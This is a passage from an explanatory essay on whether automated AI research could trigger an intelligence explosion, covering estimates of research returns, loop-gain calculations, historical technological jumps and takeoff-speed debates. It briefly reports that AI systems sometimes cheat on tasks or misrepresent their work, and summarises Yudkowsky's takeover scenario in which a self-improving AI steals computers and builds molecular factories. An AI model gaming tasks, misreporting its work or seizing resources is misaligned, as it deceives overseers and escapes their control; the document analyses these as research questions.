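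The full equation gave a much lower r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests sped up progress by about 31 percent, but each doubling of efficiency slowed it by about 28 percent. If Stockfish could do its own development at these rates, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the last. The input here is the number of tests, so the result is only an indirect guide to what more AI researchers could achieve by thinking.

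Erdil and colleagues had only one measured rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software. They counted the people who had published papers in a field as its researchers. For each field, they began with a range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and used the single observation to narrow it.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
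| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are close to the 1.45 and 1.66 given by simple division. For chess, simple division gave a figure nearly three times too high. A correction of that size would lower the computer vision estimate to about 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect the same correction, but one observation is not enough to rule it out.

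The highest estimate has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to SAT solvers as better hardware had.

They also re-examined the American data from which Bloom and colleagues had estimated an r of about a third for the whole economy. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for separating λ from β. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity. Anyone who believes on other grounds that research drives productivity can still use the estimate of r, but the American data alone give little support for that belief.

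*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) discusses estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the 90 percent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range lies wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models misspecified, so they want experiments.

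Chan and colleagues nevertheless calculate how fast progress would accelerate if the central estimates were right and AI did all the research. They average the estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

This λ is surprisingly high, since economists usually put λ below 1. It implies that twice as many researchers find 2.6 times as many ideas a year. With the same r of about 1.39 but a λ of 0.5, the tenfold acceleration would take about 44 months, giving people more than twice as long to react.

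### Adjusting for what the data leave out

Eth and Davidson take most of their evidence from this work by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They add an estimate for algorithms in general. The efficiency of algorithms on large problems improved by a median of 28 percent a year, and the number of American programmers grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. They call the assumptions behind this figure questionable.

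They then adjust the estimates upwards. Developers also improve AI systems after the main stage of training, for instance with better scaffolds, and this might double r. Some progress consists of new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, and this might double it again. Their best guess is that r lies between about 1 and 4.

Holding hardware constant lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2. Researchers had more computing power every year and could run more experiments, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from hardware. Each new generation of hardware also made new kinds of algorithm practical, and researchers could make the easiest discoveries at each scale. With fixed hardware, that supply of easy discoveries would stop.

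Better software would offset part of the loss by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers might also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software-driven explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI can do all the research, hardware stays constant and society does not intervene. Most of their adjustments to r are judgements rather than measurements. The central estimate of r for computer vision is 1.4, and the critical value is 1. Doubling or halving r is a larger change than the gap between those two values, so whether r exceeds 1 depends largely on the adjustments.

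Some evidence supports the concern about hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues which found that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scales. A well-known example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains only when computing power is plentiful. If most progress is of this kind, a laboratory with fixed hardware would soon run out of useful improvements.

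Another possible explanation for the finding is that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large machines because they expected larger machines every year. If AI systems had to work with fixed hardware, they might look for algorithms that make better use of it. Past data cannot show how many such algorithms exist.

Another difficulty is that the estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can *train* a system of a given ability, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently developers can *run* it. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months, according to OpenAI figures that Eth and Davidson cite. It is unknown whether the returns to research on training and running are as similar for language models.

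The returns must also fall eventually, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson think that limit is probably far off. By a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and the age of thirty, and by early 2025 companies were training their largest systems with nearly 10^26. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, training could become about a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning, and even human learning may not be the limit.

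These papers don't independently confirm one another. Davidson and Houlden (2025) say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their model and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and co-authors published in 2024. A mistake in those few estimates would affect much of the literature.

### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. They define self-sustaining acceleration as faster and faster progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. It occurs when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

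returns to research × research boost × capability gain.

The *returns to research* are the returns ratio r for algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is high when developers need little computing power to train a system of a given ability. The *capability gain* is the rise in AI ability that comes from more efficient algorithms, and the *research boost* is the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI.

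They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. The choice of scale does not affect the answer. If Epoch AI doubled every score, each improvement in algorithms would add twice as many points, but each point would mean half as much extra research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the returns to research from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore 1.

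The estimate of the capability gain comes from comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of computing power, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. The estimate relies on the assumption that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect as doubling computing power.

The research boost is the hardest to measure, so they first calculate how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. With returns of 1 and a capability gain of 6.5, the product exceeds 1 if the boost is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7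 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

They then estimate the actual boost. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with a coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude. If that speed-up built up evenly over the 16 points, each point added roughly 9 percent (ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087).

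Cunningham and colleagues conclude that 9 percent is below the required 15 percent. The corresponding loop gain is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. If algorithms become 10 percent more efficient, AI gains about 0.62 points, research effort rises by about 5.5 percent, and algorithms eventually become another 5.5 percent more efficient. The next round adds about 3 percent, and each later round adds less. The engineers became four times as fast over the 16 points, but would have had to become nearly twelve times as fast to reach the threshold.

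If AI systems did all the research and had enough computing power for experiments, the loop gain would equal the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues put these returns at 1, which is the critical value. Their estimate is therefore not enough to determine whether fully automated research would accelerate.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Each row of the following table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. The alternative values come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, except in the last two rows, where they are illustrative.

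| Assumption | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| Original values | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year | 0.64 |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year, as in small models | 0.21 |
| AI makes researchers twice as fast | 0.28 |
| AI makes researchers 1.4 times as fast | 0.14 |
| AI makes staff four times as fast, but staff supply only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
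| Each doubling of computing power adds 3 points instead of 4.5 | 0.38 |

Only the tenfold estimate puts the loop above the threshold, and it fits badly with the other numbers. With a capability gain of 6.5, a tenfold improvement in algorithms would add 15 points a year before counting growth in computing power. Anthropic's models took well over a year to gain 16 points, even though computing power for training was growing across the industry. If algorithms do improve tenfold a year, each improvement probably adds fewer points than the calculation assumes.

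Most of the other changes lower the result. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. The speeds of 1.4 and 2 come from a METR survey of technical workers, who were also judging their own productivity. Faster engineers do not speed up research in proportion, because research also needs computing power for experiments. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which is why the table uses a third.

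The 16 points may also be the wrong distance to use, because the fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The loop gain would be 0.45 if the model the engineers were using was 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.75 if it was 12 points above.

The estimate of the returns to research is also weak because it comes from dividing two growth rates, a shortcut that gave nearly three times the fitted value for Stockfish. Cunningham and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate, but they don't expect it to work once AI changes that rate. Research effort may already be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

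Cunningham and colleagues sketch a way to estimate the research boost without relying on engineers' own sense of their speed. A laboratory can get more work from AI by using a better model or by running more copies of the same one. Estimates from 2023 imply that a gain of one point on the index is equivalent to running about 15 to 30 percent more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI gives the research boost.

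They stop the calculation there because they know of no data on the share, but the formula gives the share needed to reach the threshold. If a point is worth 30 percent more copies, running AI would have to take up just over half of all research spending. If a point is worth only 15 percent more, even a share of 100 percent would give a loop gain of 0.98. At a share of 10 percent, the loop gain would be between 0.1 and 0.2. OpenAI's hundredfold rise means that the share of computing power must have started at no more than 1 percent, but it is little help in estimating the present level. The 2023 estimates also predate the models that now do most of this work, so the result is at best a rough check.

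### An average can hide a rise

The figure of 9 percent is an average over all 16 points. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.25 times as fast and the next eight sped it up by a further factor of 3.2. The total speedup would still be fourfold, but the loop gain would have risen from 0.18 to 0.95. A company could be very close to the threshold even if its average over the whole period looked safely low.

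Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been strengthening, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were of almost no use to researchers. They also cite a comparison by Anthropic of decisions made by models and human researchers in AI research. Models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

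An experiment by METR gives some reason to doubt that AI research has passed the threshold. It gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement by human contributors to the same project took about $2,500 worth of work. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made hardly any further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This is what one would expect if AI is good at finding easy improvements and quickly uses them up. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one small task, and they provide little evidence about how the next generation of agents will do.

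AI research might also pass the threshold only temporarily, as happened in one of Burtsev's scenarios. Suppose AI becomes very good at improving the low-level code that runs on chips, and this code now uses half of a chip's capacity. Better code could double the speed once, but further improvements would have to come from elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of its own development more than others. Ord's warning about measurements over a finite range applies here too, since a loop gain above 1 this year would not show how long the acceleration would last.

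Their calculation also leaves out the slower economic loops, so the gain for the industry as a whole could be higher than 0.56.

The index may not measure the right ability either. It covers many kinds of task, but the software loop depends only on skill at AI research. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where it can test its own work, and remain mediocre at tasks with no quick test. Progress in algorithms might then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

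### What the companies' figures measure

AI companies publish numbers that look like more direct evidence. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The company also reported that the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported that it uses AI assistance in practically every part of the company.

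Loop gain measures how much more research the next improvement in AI would produce, while the share of automated work measures how much AI does now, so a large share does not imply a gain above 1. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work at one laboratory, but a better model would not speed up the rest, which limits the pace of research. The loop gain there is zero. If AI does only 10 percent of the work at another laboratory, but each extra point on the index raises research productivity by 20 percent, the loop gain is about 1.2 by Cunningham and colleagues' formula.

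The share also limits the speed-up. Automating 26 percent of the work would make research at most 1.35 times as fast if nothing else changed, by the same arithmetic that gives a tenfold limit at 90 percent. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with work that it does not do alone, or smaller, because some of the automated work may be extra tasks that nobody would have paid an engineer to do.

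How fast the share rises is more informative. Going from 1 to 26 percent would make research at most 1.34 times as fast, again if nothing else changed. At the required 15 percent per point, that speedup is enough for about two points on the index. If Anthropic's best models gained more than two points between March and August, this automation alone did not bring the loop to the threshold.

Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This does not mean that progress rose eightfold, because AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and much of AI research is deciding which experiments to run. AI systems that succeed in tests also do not always succeed in real work. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still sometimes cheat on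 tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. It recommends tracking how researchers divide their time and how much companies spend on equipment rather than people. These figures would show whether people are moving to tasks that AI cannot do, and whether those tasks are becoming the bottleneck.

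### Below the threshold, but perhaps not far

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan and colleagues, concludes that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it. Chan's 21 co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

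Chan and colleagues' conclusion has weight as the judgement of many prominent people, but it is not a second measurement, because they cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper for it. They also expect rapid automation to narrow the remaining gap. This is plausible, though a rising share of automated work need not raise the loop gain by the same amount. The evidence that the loop is still below the threshold is better than the evidence about how soon it will get there. Most reasonable changes to the calculation leave today's gain below 1, whereas the claim that the gain is rising depends on indirect signs and company reports.

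Better data could narrow the uncertainty considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A cheap way to study bottlenecks would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, AI systems doing research would face the same limit.

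They also suggest a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity, in which a company gives some teams a newer model and others an older one. If the output of similar teams typically varies by about 50 percent, a standard calculation gives the number of teams needed to distinguish a boost of 9 percent per index point from one of 15 percent. The company would need about 870 teams in each group if the models were one point apart, but only 14 if they were eight points apart. The smaller trial is practical for a large company, but it would measure the average boost over eight points and could miss a rise in the boost among the newest models.

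## Whether passing the threshold brings sudden change

If a company ran such a trial and learned that its loop gain had just passed 1, its engineers would probably have noticed nothing unusual. Suppose AI systems improve software without human help, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. If r is 1.1, the second doubling ends in month 23 and the third in month 34. If r is 0.9, they end in months 25 and 39. After three doublings, the runaway process is only five months ahead of the fading one. The difference becomes obvious much later. The tenth doubling ends after less than eight years if r is 1.1 and after more than fourteen if r is 0.9.

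Crossing the threshold does not in itself bring sudden change. If the gain rises slowly through 1, the growth rate stops falling, stays level for a while and then begins to rise. A growing supply of chips could hide even this change. Burtsev's scenarios also show no sharp change at the critical value. Anyone who expects a sudden change therefore needs another reason, such as a gain far above 1 or a very short generation time.

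### Four meanings of "discontinuous"

People who argue about "discontinuous" progress use the word in at least four ways. It can mean a jump in level, when one new product brings as much progress as decades at the earlier rate, or a break in the growth rate, when a trend becomes steeper. Some people also call a change discontinuous if it comes faster than laws, companies and public bodies can respond, and others if nobody could have forecast it.

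Faster growth, a large jump, surprise and pressure on institutions to act quickly often occur without one another. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Growth sped up, but output did not jump by much more than it had in other centuries. The first intercontinental missiles, in 1957, cut the time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, argues that anyone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this enormous jump. By contrast, physicists thought that theory ruled out superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, above about 30 kelvin. The discovery in 1987 of one that worked above 90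 kelvin was a surprise, but hardly any institution had to act quickly because of it.

Fast progress can overwhelm institutions even if it is steady. The blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, with consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Chan and colleagues add that AI may speed up a threat more than the defence against it. It could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine.

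A loop gain just above 1 produces none of the four by itself. Growth continues from its existing level at almost the same rate, and its speed depends on the generation time. Feedback does not make the future unpredictable either. Fermi could forecast when his reactor would cross the threshold, and Vinge based his argument for unpredictability on the level of intelligence machines would reach rather than on feedback.

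### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps in level in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly lay outside it.

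Grace and colleagues examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress, 39 of them large. Many of the trends were too short or noisy for the jumps to mean much. Only 14 of the large jumps were robust, and ten events caused them. The last column of the table below summarises what Grace considers the likely reasons for these jumps.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Likely reason |
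|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 B.C. | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of much faster growth |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A working cable after the first had failed |
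| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Germany gave up accuracy for range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A valuable crossing and a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physics and huge investment |
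| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete with ships for the record crossing speed until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then rose to about four times the speed of the fastest liner, because it reflected sixteen years of gains in speed all at once. AI research could go the same way. Systems might improve steadily at parts of a research project for years with little effect on the pace of research, and then become able to carry out whole projects unaided. The pace would then jump because systems had crossed a capability threshold, whatever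 the loop gain.

Nuclear weapons depend on a chain reaction, but passing its critical threshold was not enough to cause an explosion. Fermi's pile had already passed it in 1942 and produced half a watt. Bomb designers got an explosion by pushing k far beyond 1, perhaps to 2.3 according to Yudkowsky. At that value, each turn of the loop more than doubles the number of neutrons, while doubling took the pile over a thousand turns. Grace also points to the Manhattan Project's cost, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and to timing, since a bomb was already worth a very large effort by the time physicists understood that it was possible.

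About 32 percent of the trends in the study contained a large, robust jump, but the researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain one, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on the base rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the author supposes, the rate would be 8 percent.

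Jumps were also more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 jumps per trend, than in all other measures, which had 0.7. A single AI benchmark may therefore be more likely to jump than the overall productivity of AI research, which depends on many abilities at once. Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning that further fast progress may follow.

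The study included two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years in either. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because ten years is a long time in a fast-moving field. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it improves a hundred-million-fold in ten years. At that rate, a sixfold improvement overnight would be a jump of only about one year, far too small for the study to record. Yet it would let a laboratory with fully automated research run six times as many AI researchers.

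### Bostrom's crossover point

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the best-known case for a rapid transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called the transition slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow transition unlikely. He modeled the rate of improvement in intelligence as effort divided by recalcitrance (resistance to improvement), so a fast transition needs effort to rise steeply, recalcitrance to be low, or both.

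Effort to improve a system might rise first because its promise attracts money and staff, and later because the system works on itself. Bostrom's crossover point is the stage after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Growth need not change at that point. Suppose people supply one unit of effort throughout, the system starts by supplying none, and recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant at a level that lets total effort double every year. The system reaches the crossover after one year, when it supplies half the effort. It supplies three quarters after two years and seven eighths after three, but total effort still only doubles each year. If recalcitrance rose quickly enough, progress would slow even though the system was doing nearly all the work.

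Much therefore depends on recalcitrance, and Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be low at about human level. A project might lack one key insight and advance suddenly on finding it. A system that had just learned to read well could absorb the contents of the internet. The range of human ability may also be narrow compared with the range of possible minds, so a system could quickly go from below the least intelligent person to above the most intelligent. There might also be a "hardware overhang", meaning that when someone writes the right software, there are already enough computers to run vast numbers of copies.

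The argument about reading looks weaker now, because developers have trained language models on internet text from the start, so most of that gain came gradually and well before human level. The argument about a hardware overhang has held up better. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a day. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands of people leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's.

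Such an overhang would cause a jump only if the systems were of little use until the last improvement. If they took over the work gradually, much of the acceleration would come earlier.

### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about who would benefit from such an acceleration. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull away from the rest of the world, while Hanson expected the gains to spread. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that for transhumanists the debate has the iconic status of the Lincoln-Douglas debates.

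Hanson argues from how innovation usually works. Progress comes from many small improvements by many teams, which copy, buy and sell one another's work, so a project that tried to invent everything itself would fall behind. Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes this position, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In this view, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, even when AI reaches human level. As machines get cheaper, they do more of the world's work, and economic growth speeds up smoothly. Hanson still expected growth to become very fast, predicting that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

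Yudkowsky thought that an AI's improvements would compound inside the project that made them. In his scenario, the first AI to get sustainable returns from improving itself rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computers. By the time these gains run out, it can predict protein structures. It emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories and much faster processors. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that did not improve itself, has since made protein structure prediction routine before any such takeoff. That slightly favours Hanson's view, though it doesn't show what a system with many such abilities could do.

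Faster progress can widen the gap between projects even if the leader doesn't keep its secrets for long. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available AI models lag the best closed ones by four months. With software doubling every 4.5 months, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.9. If progress were ten times faster and the lag were still four months, the factor would be nearly 500. But followers could also use AI to copy faster, and if their lag shrank to twelve days, the factor would again be about 1.9. Whether the gap widens therefore depends on how quickly ideas and models spread once research speeds up, and either outcome is possible with a loop gain above 1.

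### Christiano's test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes a simpler argument for gradual change. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The earlier AI will already transform the world, and it will also improve itself, though more slowly. Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons are a large exception to this pattern.

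The strongest objection Christiano considers comes from human evolution. People and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only people build laboratories, so a small improvement seems to have made an enormous difference. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also lists this as a reason AGI might be an exception to the low base rate of large jumps. Christiano replies that evolution favours whatever helps an animal leave offspring now. It did not select chimpanzees for skill at science, so that ability stayed undeveloped. Developers try to make every version of an AI useful, so the AI just below the threshold should be far more useful than a chimpanzee. This is a good reply, but developers can improve only what they know how to measure or train, so some abilities might still arrive late and together.

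To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one a probability of about one third, according to the Astral Codex Ten post. Yudkowsky expects no such period of warning, and has described a future in which growth stays at about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds.

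Christiano's test does not distinguish growth with accelerating feedback from growth without it. If world output follows the power law with p equal to 2, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. The takeoff counts as slow, yet output reaches infinity one year after the one-year doubling ends. Growth under a power law counts as slow whenever p is 3 or less, because each doubling then takes at least a quarter as long as the one before.

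Steady exponential growth in AI can fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output triples every year and AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.012 | 1.012 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 7.1% |
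| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

World output first doubles in a single year between years 4 and 5. In the four years before that it rises by 98 percent, just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output rose fivefold every year, world output would grow by only a third in the four years before its first one-year doubling. AI output grows at a constant percentage rate in both cases. World output accelerates because AI starts as a negligible part of the economy and becomes most of it.

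The test is still useful for Christiano's question of how much warning the economy would give. It is less useful to someone worried that a single company's systems might become very powerful while the company used them mainly for its own research. A takeoff could also pass the test and still leave little time. In Davidson's earlier model of AI progress, as *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports it, AI goes from 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

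### How much progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model covers only the software loop, starting when a company deploys AI that can do all of the company's AI research. They run the model many times, drawing values for three main inputs from ranges. The immediate speed-up in software progress is about 2 to 32 times, r starts between about 0.4 and 3.6, and software can improve by about 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches its limits. They let r fall as software approaches those limits.

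They estimate a probability of about 60 percent that the software loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from more and better chips, although only software improves in the model.

A simplified calculation shows how much these results depend on r. Suppose the initial speed-up is eightfold, λ is 1, software previously doubled every 4.5 months, and software accounts for half of recent AI progress. If r is 1, the first year brings eight years' worth of software progress, or four years of total AI progress. If r is 0.7, progress slows from the start, and the year brings only about 1.3 years of total progress. If r is 1.4, the equation's solution goes to infinity in just over three months, so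 the outcome depends on the ceiling and on Ord's floor on the generation time.

The milder outcome, four years of progress in one, therefore doesn't require passing the threshold, because a constant eightfold speed-up is enough. The more extreme outcome, ten years of progress in one, requires either acceleration or a very large initial speed-up. If r is 1, the initial speed-up would have to be twentyfold.

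That first day is partly an artefact of the model. If AI takes over research piece by piece, as it seems to be doing, companies will get much of the initial speed-up before automation is complete, so the same total acceleration would be spread over a longer period and give more warning. The probabilities also depend on input ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose by judgement, so they are best read as a summary of informed opinion about those inputs.

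### Ceilings and S-curves

Growth that starts exponentially often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off near a ceiling. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that this is the normal form of growth in nature, and that forecasters who extrapolate an exponential have mistaken the early part of an S-curve for the whole. Modis had compiled a list of milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to modern technology, which Kurzweil used as evidence of acceleration. Modis instead fitted an S-curve to the milestones. On his curve, the rate of change peaked around the end of the twentieth century and would decline afterward.

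Modis is right that acceleration cannot continue forever, but his curve needs evidence too. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 percent slower than an exponential, so early data give almost no information about where the ceiling lies. A list of milestones makes the problem worse, because someone has to decide which events are important enough to include.

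The usual reply to arguments from limits is that a distant ceiling has little effect on growth until the technology gets close to it. Suppose a technology can still improve 1,024-fold, or ten doublings. On the simplest S-curve, it gets halfway to the ceiling after ten of its initial doubling times, while an unlimited exponential would get there after nine. If the ceiling were 60 doublings away, the delay at the halfway point would still be one doubling time. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suggest that effective computing power, which counts both the number of computers and the efficiency of their software, could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude, or about 66 to 100 doublings, before reaching physical limits. Davidson and Houlden's range for software alone is about 20 to 53 doublings.

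This reply is incomplete because the ceiling isn't the only thing that can slow growth. Improvements may become so hard to find that r falls below 1 long before technology reaches a physical limit, for example after five doublings out of a possible fifty. How long an acceleration lasts depends on how r changes along the way, so it can't be inferred from the physical limit alone.

Shipbuilding is a small example of a trend that pointed to infinity and stopped. Grace found that the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had grown along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the navy's accelerating curve. Its owners never filled its holds,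 and when a rock tore open its hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough to take it. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The trend stopped because there was too little traffic to pay for ships of that size and ports could not yet handle them. Physics was not the limit, since far larger ships sail today.

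## The dates futurists have predicted

Forecasters have predicted dates for the singularity in three ways. Some extend a trend, usually in computing, to a level they assume to be critical. Others extend a growth curve until it goes to infinity or jumps to a new rate. Since 2025, a few have simulated AI systems gradually taking over AI research. These forecasts can fail because the trend reaches the assumed level without a singularity occurring, growth stops following the curve, or the simulation relies on bad guesses about its inputs.

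### A trend and a critical level

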